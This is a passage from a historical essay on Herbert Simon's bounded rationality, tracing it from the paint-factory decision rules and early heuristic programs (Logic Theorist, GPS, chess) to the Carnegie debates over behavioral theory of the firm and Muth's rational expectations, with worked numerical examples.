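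The rules also correct for bad forecasts. If customers buy more than the manager expected, inventory falls and the rules raise production the next month, much as a thermostat responds to a cold room. The optimal plan for the paint factory therefore included the feedback that Simon and Cooper had associated with adaptive behavior, so their contrast between rational and adaptive systems was less sharp than it had sounded.

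To forecast orders for hundreds of paints, Holt adapted a method from Robert Brown, a management consultant. Each month the forecaster adds a fixed fraction of the latest error to the old forecast. If the forecast was 100, sales were 120 and the fraction is one fifth, the new forecast is 104. Holt added adjustments for trends and seasons. Peter Winters, a graduate student, tested the method on an IBM computer and found it more accurate than the others then in use. It also needs little stored data, since the old forecast reflects all earlier sales.

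The team, which by then included John Muth, another graduate student at the school, published its results as *Planning Production, Inventories, and Work Force* (1960).

### Why only the average matters

A forecast may put orders at 104 units, but orders could turn out to be 70 or 150. Simon proved in 1956 that when costs are quadratic, a manager can treat the expected, or average, value of orders as if it were certain and still arrive at the same plan for the coming month as someone who used the whole probability distribution. He called this result certainty equivalence.

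Suppose a factory has to choose its production before it knows its orders, and consider two situations in which expected orders are 100 units:

- Even: orders will be 90 or 110, with equal chances.
- Lopsided: orders will be 80 with a chance of ¾, or 160 with a chance of ¼.

The table gives the expected cost of five production levels. In the quadratic columns, the cost is the square of the gap between production and orders. In the others, each unsold unit costs $1 and each unit short costs $2.

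| Production | Quadratic, even | Quadratic, lopsided | $1 over / $2 short, even | $1 over / $2 short, lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 500 | 1,600 | $40.00 | **$40.00** |
| 90 | 200 | 1,300 | $20.00 | $42.50 |
| 100 | **100** | **1,200** | $15.00 | $45.00 |
| 110 | 200 | 1,300 | **$10.00** | $47.50 |
| 120 | 500 | 1,600 | $20.00 | $50.00 |

With quadratic costs, the best choice is 100 in both situations. For production Q and orders with mean μ and variance σ², the expected cost is

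(Q − μ)² + σ²

The variance, which measures how widely orders spread around their mean, is 100 in the even situation and 1,200 in the lopsided one. In each situation, it adds the same amount to the cost of every production level, so uncertainty raises the factory's costs but doesn't change which level it should choose.

With the other cost function, running short costs twice as much as having paint left over, so the manager has to know how likely a shortage is at each level of production. The factory should make 110 units in the even situation and 80 in the lopsided one. A manager who knew only that expected orders were 100 could not tell which amount to make.

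For a plan that covers many months, next month's situation must also depend linearly on this month's, as it does when inventory equals the old inventory plus production minus orders. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, credit the result to Simon and the economist Henri Theil and describe it as a two-step procedure. The first step is to find the best plan for someone with perfect foresight, and the second is to replace the known future values with forecasts. Muth later relied on the theorem in his theory of rational expectations.

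Simon wrote in the 1970s that nobody on the team had thought real costs were quadratic, as the theorem assumes, and that a quadratic function cannot represent the more realistic case in which errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. Holt gave examples of decisions that require more than the average. A refiner scheduling heating oil needs the probabilities of various forecasting errors, and a firm that holds a reserve against surprises needs to know how likely unusually high orders are.

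### What the rules saved

The team calculated how the factory would have performed under the rules over six years and compared this with its actual performance. It concluded that costs would have been 8.5 percent lower each year. A person with a desk calculator could work out the constants in the rules in three hours, and each month's decision then took five minutes.

The constants depended on rough estimates of the factory's costs. Simon and Holt had written in 1954 that a good rule should therefore not be very sensitive to errors in those estimates. The team found that if it estimated costs at twice or half their true value, following the resulting rules would cost only 11 percent more than following the correct ones. The simplified example behaves similarly. A manager who doubles the weight on missed demand from 3 to 6 makes 97 units instead of 95 and pays about 6 percent more than necessary.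 One who halves it to 1.5 makes 92 and pays 12 percent more. Costs change slowly near the optimum, so a slightly wrong plan is usually almost as good as the best one.

More than twenty years after the team published the method, no company was reported to be using it. *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* reexamined the original figures and found that the managers could have made nearly all of the saving by changing only the amount of inventory they held in reserve. Their main mistake was a badly chosen reserve level, which they could have corrected without optimizing production and employment together every month. The paint factory is therefore poor evidence that the rules would save much in other factories, although they still might.

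Economists at RAND also had trouble getting people to use their results. *Implementation Rationality* (Klein 2015) describes their work on the kits of spare parts that bombers would carry to overseas bases in a war. The economists ranked parts by how much protection each gave, per pound, against a grounded aircraft. In their calculations, a kit chosen this way cut the share of unmet requests for parts from 42 to 27 percent. The Air Force put the method into its supply manual, but Murray Geisler, one of the economists, saw little sign that anyone used it.

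### Rules, patrons and optimization

Simon accepted formal rules. In a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article, he and his colleagues called their method "more rational than judgment based on experience and informed hunch" and praised mathematics for forcing managers to make their assumptions explicit.

The Air Force paid for Simon's work on servomechanisms, and the Office of Naval Research paid for both the paint-factory study and the Cowles Commission work that led to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. His doubts about optimization need not have troubled these funders. Klein points out that the armed forces usually wanted proof that a new procedure was better than the existing one, and did not insist that it be proven optimal.

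Simon's position on optimization is harder to determine, because he practiced it and criticized it in the same years. In his Nobel lecture, he tried to reconcile the two by saying that the paint-factory rules were optimal for a simplified world and at best satisfactory in the real one, so whoever used them was satisficing. He could have invented this explanation afterward, but a 1955 Navy memorandum he wrote with Holt and Modigliani supports it. The memorandum describes a choice between working with the real situation, which required nearly insuperable computations, and simplifying the costs so that the problem could be solved exactly. The team therefore argued for its quadratic costs instead of inheriting them, since at the time it named an alternative and gave a reason for rejecting it.

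However, this reconciliation stretches the word "satisficing". The paint-factory rules minimize a cost function and involve no search or aspiration level. If optimizing in a simplified model counts as satisficing, nearly every economic calculation does too, because every economist simplifies. Simon came close to accepting this when he joked in the lecture that economists believe businessmen maximize but know that economic theorists satisfice.

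Simon rejected the inference that a calculation useful for making decisions also describes how people make them. A manager may do well to follow a rule that is optimal for a simplified factory, but this does not show that managers already behave as if they had found the best plan for the real one. Simon still told his Nobel audience that he had been part of the mathematical turn in economics, admired it, and would be unhappy to return to the world before it.

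In a comment published with Holt's paper, Martin Shubik of General Electric wrote that he had not yet found a precise statement of the axioms that Simon's "satisficing man" obeys. He thought Holt's account of forecasting and planning suggested a way to reconcile satisficing man with the economists' rational man. But by asking for axioms, Shubik was judging satisficing by the standards of the theory it was supposed to replace.

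### How historians have placed him

Klein argues that bounded rationality grew out of the computing limits of this contract work. The military wanted rules that people could compute and apply, and Simon had to approximate to supply them. He then proposed that economists model consumers and businessmen as people who also have to approximate. Klein quotes a 1954 Navy memorandum in which he and Holt called a theory of rational decisions "a theory of how to decide", given certain information and computing capacities. During the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, SCOOP's staff wanted to maximize the tonnage of coal and food that reached the city, but their punched-card machines could not handle the full problem, so they too had to approximate, using a cruder model.

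The dates count against the strongest version of this argument. Simon worked out much of his model of choice in discussions in the summer of 1952, before the Navy project began, so the paint factory cannot have given him the idea. The earlier Air Force contract might have, but his doubts were older. In his Nobel lecture, Simon traced them to a study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together and seemed to agree on their aims, yet they kept quarreling over how to divide money between maintenance and supervision. According to his economics books, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. They could not, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either.

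This is a recollection from more than forty years later, but *Administrative Behavior* confirms that Simon was writing about the limits of reason by 1947. The limits in that book are habits, values and missing knowledge, but by 1953 he was writing about "organisms of limited computational capacity". The contract work may well explain this change of emphasis, which mattered a great deal once he began building programs. It does not explain why he first doubted economic man, and Klein herself notes that he had considered limited rationality before.

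Erickson and colleagues see Simon's quarrel with the optimizers as a dispute within Cold War rationality, which fits his attitude to rules and to military money. Hunter Crowther-Heyck's 2005 biography gives more weight to Simon as a builder of institutions. As Klein summarizes the biography, Simon used hiring, firing and grant proposals to assemble teams that would study control and choice mathematically, and he also fought with Carnegie's economists for decades. These accounts are compatible, since Simon could help build a school and still disagree with many of the people in it.

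Philip Mirowski, in *Machine Dreams* (2002), treats military science and the computer as central to the remaking of postwar economics, and discusses Simon's Air Force-funded work with the Cowles Commission. Esther-Mirjam Sent follows Simon's move from studying organizations to simulating thought on computers. Military funding and computers help explain the tools he took up, but they explain his doubts about optimization less well, because the same Air Force grant, at the same school, paid Charnes and Cooper to spread linear programming. Mie Augier, by contrast, finds a single theme throughout his career. Simon seems to have agreed, writing in his autobiography that he would not mind if people described all his work as largely a gloss on *Administrative Behavior*. The playground study supports Augier's view that the same problem continued to interest him, though his methods did change, as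 Sent says.

In *Simon and the Sirens*, Daston doubts that bounded rationality moved far from the economics it criticized. She argues that it is still a search for the most efficient means to a given end. It also restricts the reasoning it allows, which she compares to putting on a blindfold rather than admitting to poor eyesight, and it tends to leave little room for reasonable deliberation. Several of her examples, such as ancient physicians who refused to speculate about the hidden causes of disease, come from other people's work and tell us little about Simon. But the paint factory project supports her, because the team offered to replace the managers' monthly deliberations with five minutes of arithmetic and considered this an improvement.

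Daston's point about deliberation fits Simon's account of individual choice less well. His chess player is deliberating when she drops a flawed attack and looks for another, and in the 1970s he defined procedural rationality by the quality of a person's deliberation. But if Daston means judgment that no set of rules could capture, she is right that Simon wanted to do without it. He thought rules could describe much of what people call judgment, and from the mid-1950s he tried to show this by writing the rules as computer programs.

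## Heuristic programs as satisficing machines, 1955–1975

Simon's 1955 theory described choosers who stop at the first acceptable option, but it did not specify the order in which they look at their options. A computer needs an instruction for every step, so Simon and two colleagues from RAND, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, had to specify one when they began to write programs that solved problems.

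Newell had learned about problem solving from the mathematician George Pólya. According to *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), he took every class Pólya taught, though he was a freshman in physics. Pólya's book *How to Solve It* (1945) advises students who are stuck to recall a similar problem, or to start from the answer and work backward. Pólya called this kind of reasoning heuristic. Programmers came to use "heuristic" for a rule that narrows a search and often works, but is not guaranteed to.

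RAND moved Newell to Pittsburgh to work with Simon. The two conceived their first heuristic program, the Logic Theorist, in December 1955, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes Newell's aim from that autumn onward as understanding the human mind by simulating it on a computer.

### The Logic Theorist

The program searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived mathematics from a few axioms of logic. The book's early theorems belong to the propositional calculus, the logic of "not", "or" and "implies". Simon later recalled that he chose the book largely because he had a copy on his shelf.

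A computer could find such proofs by exhaustive search. It would derive everything that follows from the axioms in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on until it reached the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who might eventually type every book in the museum. They estimated that the algorithm would take thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45, which is quite simple.

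Newell and Simon described their alternative in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956). The Logic Theorist starts from the theorem it has to prove and works backward, using three main methods:

- Substitution: it looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the new theorem when other expressions replace its letters.
- Detachment: to prove B, it looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tries to prove A.
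- Chaining: to prove "A implies C", it looks for a known theorem "A implies B" and then tries to prove "B implies C", or does the same from the other end.

Theorem 2.45 states that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. An earlier theorem states that if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A. If we put p for A and "p or q" for B, the second half of the earlier theorem becomes Theorem 2.45. Detachment therefore leaves the smaller problem of proving that p implies "p or q", which another earlier theorem covers. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to find a proof of 2.45.

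The program also saved work by comparing rough features of two expressions, such as how many different letters each contained, before trying to match them in detail. If the features differed too much, it skipped the detailed match. This test could discard a theorem that would have led to a proof.

Simon tried out the design in January 1956 by giving his wife, his children and some graduate students a card each and having each person carry out one part of the program. Shaw later ran it on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, and for theorem 2.85 it found a better proof than the book's, as History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* recounts. It ran out of time or memory on most of the other 14.

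The Logic Theorist satisfices in Simon's sense, since it searches selectively and stops at the first proof it finds, even if a shorter one exists. But it is a mild case, because a proof is either valid or invalid, so the problem itself determined which outcomes were satisfactory. Nobody had to choose an aspiration level, and the program could not lower one when its search went badly.

### Wang's systematic program

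In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for an IBM computer that proved the same theorems without heuristics. His method takes a statement apart by removing one "not", "or" or "implies" at each step, so the pieces keep getting shorter and the process has to end.

For theorem 2.45, the program has to show that p is false whenever "p or q" is false. This is the same as showing that "p or q" is true whenever p is true. The program then takes the "or" apart and checks whether at least one of p and q is true whenever p is true. Since p appears on both sides, the theorem holds. If the program breaks a statement down fully and the two sides have no letter in common, it has found a case in which the statement is false.

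Wang published the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960).

| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| The 52 theorems | 38 proved | All proved in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | No proof after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |
| A statement that is not a theorem | No proof, and no verdict | A disproof |

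Wang's program went on to prove all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia*. This took about 37 minutes, all but three of them spent reading and printing. The two programs ran on different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable. But Wang's method was certain to settle any statement of this kind, given enough time and memory, while the Logic Theorist could miss a proof however long it ran.

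Wang thought it unfair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with "a particularly inefficient algorithm". He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that his rivals had "failed even to kill the chicken". He would have preferred the word "strategy" to "heuristic", which suggested an art of discovery but often meant only a partial method with no guarantee.

Minsky, another founder of AI, soon addressed this confusion. He agreed that some failures are acceptable in a heuristic program if it does better overall, but he denied that "heuristic" is the opposite of "foolproof". A rule of thumb about which branch to try first, for example, can speed up a search that will eventually cover every branch.

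Wang wanted to reserve partial strategies for problems that have no general algorithm, or no efficient one, and gave number theory as an example. Simon's case for satisficing rests on much the same condition, that the problem is too large to solve outright, but the 52 theorems did not meet it. Newell, Shaw and Simon did argue for their approach by giving a reason against an alternative, but the alternative they chose was weak.

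It can also be hard to tell in advance which problems are too large. Logicians had proved that no algorithm can settle every statement of the predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some" to the propositional calculus. Wang was surprised to find that every predicate-calculus theorem in *Principia* belongs to a simple part of the calculus that an algorithm can settle. An unfinished version of his program for this part proved about 85 percent of more than 150 such theorems in about an hour.

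### Modeling people, or solving problems

The usual reply to Wang is that he and the Carnegie group had different aims. Simon wrote in 1998 that the exact task mattered less than showing that a computer could solve a complex problem by search with "humanoid heuristics". In *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011), a thread on a logicians' mailing list, one contributor similarly thought that Wang was looking for good ways to find proofs, while Newell and Simon were studying how people might find them. The logician Martin Davis added that the Logic Theorist gave proofs from the axioms in the style of *Principia*, which Wang's program did not.

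If the Logic Theorist is a model of a student, its failures do not count against it, because a student would also miss some proofs. A program that proved everything in seconds would be a poor model of a student. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) offered programs as theories of thinking on this basis.

But Simon had also promoted heuristic programs as useful tools. In a 1957 address written with Newell, he told operations researchers that such programs would solve problems their algorithms could not. He remarked that a simple algorithm could verify proofs, whereas the Logic Theorist discovered them as a scientist would. Wang's simple algorithm also discovered proofs. The reply about aims therefore defends the Logic Theorist as psychology, but not as evidence that machines need heuristics to find these proofs.

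The historian Stephanie Dick has questioned how far the Logic Theorist modeled people. In *Of Models and Machines* (2015), one of four essays that Daston discusses in *Simon and the Sirens*, she traces how Newell, Shaw and Simon got the program to run on the JOHNNIAC. The computer had limits that no student of logic faces, so they built new tools to get around them. These included the Information Processing Language, which stored expressions as lists that could grow and shrink in the computer's small memory. Dick argues that such tools suited the machine more than they reflected human thought, and that Simon separated the limits of the mind too neatly from the tools people think with. Dick (2013), in the *iCHSTM 2013 Programme*, had already stressed how much the computer's physical makeup and Cold War research culture changed mathematical proof when people automated it.

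Her argument weakens the case for the Logic Theorist as a model of people. The program did make choices with limited computing power, but most of its failures came from the time and memory available on the JOHNNIAC, a 1950s computer. A person who gives up on theorem 2.31 probably does so for other reasons. This difference matters less if we only want to know whether a machine can work by limited search, because any machine will have some limits.

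### A chess program with an acceptance level

Chess suited Simon's argument better because no known algorithm could play it perfectly in a reasonable time. Newell, Shaw and Simon described their program in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). Simon had selected the lines of play by hand in 1955, but in this program the computer had to select them.

The program has a list of goals, such as keeping material (not losing pieces), controlling the center of the board and developing pieces from their starting squares. Each goal has its own procedure for proposing moves. The procedure for the center, for example, proposes advancing the two central pawns or making a move that prepares such an advance. The program never considers a legal move that serves none of its current goals.

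It then checks each proposed move against all the goals. Suppose the center procedure proposes advancing a pawn. The program examines the opponent's replies that matter for material and finds one that captures the pawn for nothing, so the move scores badly on material. The value of a move is a list of these results, one for each goal. Some are numbers, like the value of a captured piece, and others only record whether a feature is present. This resembles the separate payoffs for salary and climate in Simon's account of choosing a job, except that the chess program ranks its goals by importance.

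The program can choose a move by using an acceptance level. It examines the proposed moves one at a time and plays the first whose value reaches that level, without checking whether a later one is better. This is Simon's 1955 rule with a definite order of search, in which moves for the goals that matter most in the current position are examined first.

Like the house seller's price, the level has to be about right, so the programmer needs to know roughly how good the available moves tend to be.

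The program played weakly. The computers that eventually beat the best human players relied much more on speed. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine some 200 million positions a second and chose the move with the highest score it found. Simon might have called this satisficing too, as he did with the paint-factory rules, because the scores were only estimates. But within its limits, Deep Blue was maximizing. The history of chess programs therefore supports Simon's claim that players must simplify the game, and counts against his suggestion that they do best to stop at the first good move.

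### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon expected a person's mental program for mathematics to resemble the one for chess. They wrote in 1958 that there could be no theory of human problem solving if every person used an unrelated program for every task. They therefore tried to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular subject. They called the result the General Problem Solver, or GPS, and published a report on it in 1959.

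GPS works by means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal state, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it cannot apply the operation yet, it sets a new goal of making the operation possible. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so his next goal is to reach a repair shop that sells them.

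In one of their simplest logic problems, GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

| What GPS has | Difference from the goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | "Implies" in place of "or" | Rewrite "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
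| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

Instead of applying every permitted operation to every expression, as an exhaustive search would, GPS tries only the operations listed as relevant to the current difference. This method can mislead the program when reaching a goal requires briefly moving away from it. In puzzles about ferrying a group across a river, for example, someone usually has to bring the boat back, which temporarily increases the difference between where the travelers are and where they want to be.

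To test GPS as a theory of thinking, Newell and Simon had students solve similar logic problems while talking aloud and compared the transcripts with the program's steps. This was a more demanding test than counting solved problems, because a program could reach the right answer by a path no student would take. They found many similarities and some differences, but a close match with a few students cannot show that people in general think this way.

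GPS pursues a goal and sets further goals along the way, but it does not assign utilities to outcomes or weigh them by probability. At any point, it has either reached its goal or still has a difference to remove. In the 1960s, GPS was therefore an available model of a machine that works persistently toward an end without optimizing expected utility.

### The forecasts of 1957

Simon gave his address to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957, and it appeared in print early the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Simon predicted that within ten years

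- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in the "visible future". He warned his audience that there were still very few working examples. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that designed small electric motors and one that played a fair game of checkers.

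Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming, protested in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which opened with a mocking "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he thought it irresponsible to write that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell took his complaint to be that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They answered the three charges in turn and stood by their choice of words.

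Bellman was right about the dates. A computer beat the world chess champion 40 years after the address, and computers also took far longer than ten years to prove important new theorems. But Simon was right that machines could do at least these two things, which many people doubted in 1957. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him where he had published the chess prediction, Simon replied that the four forecasts were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

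Simon expected machines to match the range of the human mind because heuristic programs could work on problems that lack a numerical goal or an algorithm. This reasoning had little to do with optimization. Operations researchers, he said, could already handle well-structured problems, which have a numerical goal and a feasible method of calculation. But most of an executive's important decisions are not well structured, and most practical problems have no algorithm. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and nobody has a formula for how good a school system is. Bellman, who had devised one of the main methods for computing optimal decisions, was skeptical of Simon's prediction.

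By 1957 Simon, a leading researcher, publicly expected machines to rival people across the whole range of thought, and he based this on a model that rejected optimization. High expectations of machine intelligence therefore did not require the optimizer model. In the address, Simon described what machines would be able to do but said little about what might go wrong if they pursued the wrong ends.

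### The best order for a satisficing search

Heuristic programs must search in some order, which programmers had until then chosen by judgment. In *Optimal Problem-Solving Search* (1975), Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane asked which order was best. They imagined treasure chests buried at random among several sites, with a digger who wants just one chest, no matter which. Proving a theorem is the same kind of problem if any proof will do. Other search methods, such as A\* (1968), look for the shortest path to a goal.

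Suppose there are two sites, and what lies at one tells the digger nothing about the other.

| Site | Chance of treasure | Cost of digging |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 10 |
| Y | 0.2 | 2 |

If she starts at Y, she pays 2, and with probability 0.8 she finds nothing and has to pay another 10 to dig at X. If she starts at X, she pays 10, and half the time has to pay another 2 for Y. The expected costs are

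Y first: 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10

X first: 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11

She should start at Y, although X is more than twice as likely to hold a chest. Either way, she has a 60 percent chance of finding treasure at one site or the other, so the order affects only what she pays. In general, with chances p and costs c, Y should come first if

c<sub>Y</sub> + (1 − p<sub>Y</sub>)c<sub>X</sub> < c<sub>X</sub> + (1 − p<sub>X</sub>)c<sub>Y</sub>

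which simplifies to p<sub>Y</sub>/c<sub>Y</sub> > p<sub>X</sub>/c<sub>X</sub>. The digger should begin where each unit of cost buys the greatest chance of success. This is 0.1 per unit at Y and 0.05 at X.

Simon and Kadane also covered sites that have to be dug one layer at a time. Imagine a third site, Z, with two layers that cost 1 each. The top layer is certainly empty, but the second has a 0.3 chance of holding a chest. A digger who judged each site only by its next layer would leave Z until last and expect to pay 10.8. But the two layers together offer a 0.3 chance for a cost of 2, or 0.15 per unit of cost, which is better than Y. If she digs through both layers of Z first, then Y and then X, she expects to pay only 9. Similarly, a theorem prover may do well to start with a step that cannot finish the proof but takes little effort and opens up a promising line.

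The digger satisfices over outcomes because she stops at the first chest without comparing its contents with what she might find elsewhere. But she minimizes the expected cost of reaching it, a kind of calculation that the choosers Simon described in 1955 avoided. A machine can therefore seek only a satisfactory outcome and still optimize its search for one.

This requires the probabilities and costs, and Simon had said in 1955 that organisms do not generally know them. Rough estimates may be enough. With the original two sites, Y remains the better place to start as long as its chance of holding treasure is above 0.1, half the figure the digger assumed. If she has no idea of the chances, she cannot use the rule to choose a site and has to go back to using judgment.

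## Behavioral economics against rational expectations at Carnegie, 1955–1979

Simon's work on computers took him away from his original question of how economists should describe people in business. His colleagues at GSIA, Carnegie's business school, kept working on it and reached opposite answers. Richard Cyert and James March built bounded rationality into a theory of how companies behave. John Muth, who had worked with Simon on the paint factory, argued that economists should assume more rationality than they already did. By the late 1970s Muth's idea had reshaped macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, and Simon used part of his 1978 Nobel lecture to argue against it.

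Klein traces both bounded rationality and rational expectations to the school's Navy contract. The link is stronger for Muth, who acknowledged the contract in the first footnote of his paper, than for Simon, whose doubts predated it. The Ford Foundation was also a patron of the behavioral work. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, places that work within the foundation's effort to establish a broad behavioral social science, which included support for setting up the school.

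### Companies with targets

Economists usually treated a company as a single owner who maximizes profit. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March described a large company as a coalition of managers, workers, stockholders, suppliers and others who want different things. According to a blog summary of the book, also titled *A behavioral theory of the firm* (2024), they thought real companies generally have five goals, which concern production, inventory, sales, market share and profits. Each goal is an aspiration level that rises or falls with the company's past results.

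Managers in this theory start looking for a solution when the company misses a goal, and they look first close to the problem. Suppose a shoe company wants to sell 10,000 pairs a month and earn at least $30,000. It makes $4 on each pair, and sales have slipped to 9,000. The sales manager cuts the price by $1.20, which brings sales back to 10,000 but lowers profit to $28,000. Now the company is missing its profit goal, so the production manager finds a way to save 30 cents a pair. Profit rises to $31,000, and everyone stops searching.

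A profit maximizer would have left the price alone, since 9,000 pairs at $4 bring in $36,000. But the managers never compared the two plans. They dealt with one goal at a time, so they did not have to decide how much profit a given volume of sales was worth.

Companies that are meeting their goals also tend to spend more than they need on salaries, staff and comforts. Cyert and March called this excess "organizational slack". It protects a company in bad years, because managers can cut it before they have to change anything important. It also makes the company hard to predict. If leather becomes more expensive, a shoe company with a lot of slack may trim its staff and keep its prices the same, while a lean competitor raises its prices. An economist who knows only the price of leather cannot tell which will happen. Simon thought this put many economists off, because they did not want to give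 up predictions that follow from market conditions alone and were not used to studying companies from the inside.

The evidence for the theory came mostly from watching companies make decisions. In a related 1958 study, Simon and DeWitt Dearborn had executives read the same business case and name the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. Cyert and March also used a computer model of two competing companies. *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model at GSIA* (Augier and Prietula, 2007) calls it arguably the first computational model of organizations within a substantial theory. Simon admitted in his lecture, however, that nobody yet knew how to use the many case studies as a formal test. The facts fitted the theory almost without exception, but this supports it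 less if researchers cannot say which facts would have counted against it.

Most of the book's readers were outside economics. Argote and Greve (2007), in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting*, call it one of the most influential management books of all time.

### Muth's farm market

In 1959 Simon argued that the usual assumption of rationality could not explain how economies change over time. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), Muth cited this argument and took the opposite view, that "dynamic economic models do not assume enough rationality". Robert Lucas, who joined the Carnegie faculty in 1963, later marveled that Muth, a shy graduate student, had challenged Simon, the school's most respected professor, according to a panel transcript in *Rational Expectations* (Hoover and Young, 2013).

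Muth's complaint was that economists credited businesspeople with shrewd decisions but foolish forecasts. His main example was a crop that farmers have to plant long before they know its price. Take a potato market with invented numbers, in which quantities are in thousands of sacks:

- Buyers take 200 − 10p sacks when the price is p dollars.
- Farmers plant enough to harvest 50 + 5f sacks when they forecast a price of f dollars.

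If farmers forecast $10, they grow 100 sacks and buyers pay $10. Suppose hail destroys 40 sacks in year 1. The price rises to $14, because buyers want only 60 sacks at that price. The next year's crop depends on how farmers forecast the price. In the older "cobweb" theory, they expect last year's price.

| Year | Farmers expect | Harvest | Price | Price with rational expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
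| 1 (hail) | $10 | 60 | $14 | $14 |
| 2 | $14 | 120 | $8 | $10 |
| 3 | $8 | 90 | $11 | $10 |
| 4 | $11 | 105 | $9.50 | $10 |

In the cobweb model, farmers plant too much after a high price and too little after a low one, and they never notice the pattern. If they respond to price more strongly than buyers do, the swings grow every year.

With rational expectations, farmers forecast the price that the model itself predicts. They need a forecast f that comes true if they all act on it:

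200 − 10f = 50 + 5f

This gives f = 10. The farmers have no reason to expect more hail, so they plant as usual and the price goes straight back to $10. If they knew that blight would take 30 sacks next year, they would instead solve 200 − 10f = 20 + 5f, forecast $12, and plant a little more than usual.

Muth hypothesized that farmers' forecasts are right on average, given what anyone could know at the time. He did not think that farmers solve equations or always forecast correctly. The hypothesis can still hold if some farmers expect $8 and others $12, and if bad weather proves them all wrong, as long as their forecasts are not systematically too high or too low.

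His reason was that predictable mistakes create opportunities for profit. In year 2 of the cobweb, anyone who understood the market could see that the price would be $8 while everyone else expected $14. She could speculate in potatoes, run a better farm or sell her forecasts. As others caught on, the mistake would disappear. Farmers could not correct it simply by adopting her $8 forecast, because they would then plant for a harvest of 90 sacks and the price would be $11. Only a forecast of $10 would still be correct if all the farmers acted on it.

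Muth also relied on Simon's certainty-equivalence theorem, so the farmers in his model need to know only the expected price. Simon had meant the theorem's quadratic costs as an approximation, and he found it ironic that Muth turned them into a defense of perfect rationality. Simon suggested the name "consistent expectations" instead, since Muth's forecasting rule maximizes profit only if costs are quadratic.

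At the panel, the economist Michael Lovell went further and said that Simon's theorem already contained rational expectations, because its proof requires forecasts with the same statistical properties. But Simon needed such forecasts for a plan to be optimal, and Muth made the much bolder proposal that businesspeople actually have them.

### A fairer opponent

Muth supported his hypothesis with surveys in which an industry's average forecast was more accurate than simple extrapolation. He also cited evidence that hog prices rise and fall more slowly than the cobweb theory predicts, but Lucas later said that Muth had been beating a dead horse, since everyone already knew the cobweb was "a piece of junk".

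Farmers who learn gradually are a fairer comparison. Suppose they correct their forecast each year by half their latest error, the kind of rule Holt used to forecast paint orders. After the hail they expect $12, and the price falls to $9. It then rises to $9.75 and $9.94 over the next two years. They do nearly as well as Muth's farmers without knowing anything about demand.

How much the farmers should correct their forecast depends on what caused the error. After a hailstorm, they shouldn't change it at all. But suppose a new pest destroys 30 sacks every year from now on. In the first year the price is $13, which is $3 above the forecast. The market will settle at $12, so the farmers should raise their forecast by $2, two thirds of their error. Muth showed that the right fraction for a lasting change depends on how strongly buyers and farmers respond to price, and in this market it is 10/(10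 + 5).

So a rule of thumb can be perfect for one kind of disturbance and poor for another. Muth's hypothesis requires farmers, on average, to know which kind they face, but he did not explain how they find out. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, called the later literature "strangely vague" about how people could achieve the rationality it assumed. Simon had the same objection. Klein reports that Simon thought rational expectations proved that a self-fulfilling forecast exists but did not supply a method for making one.

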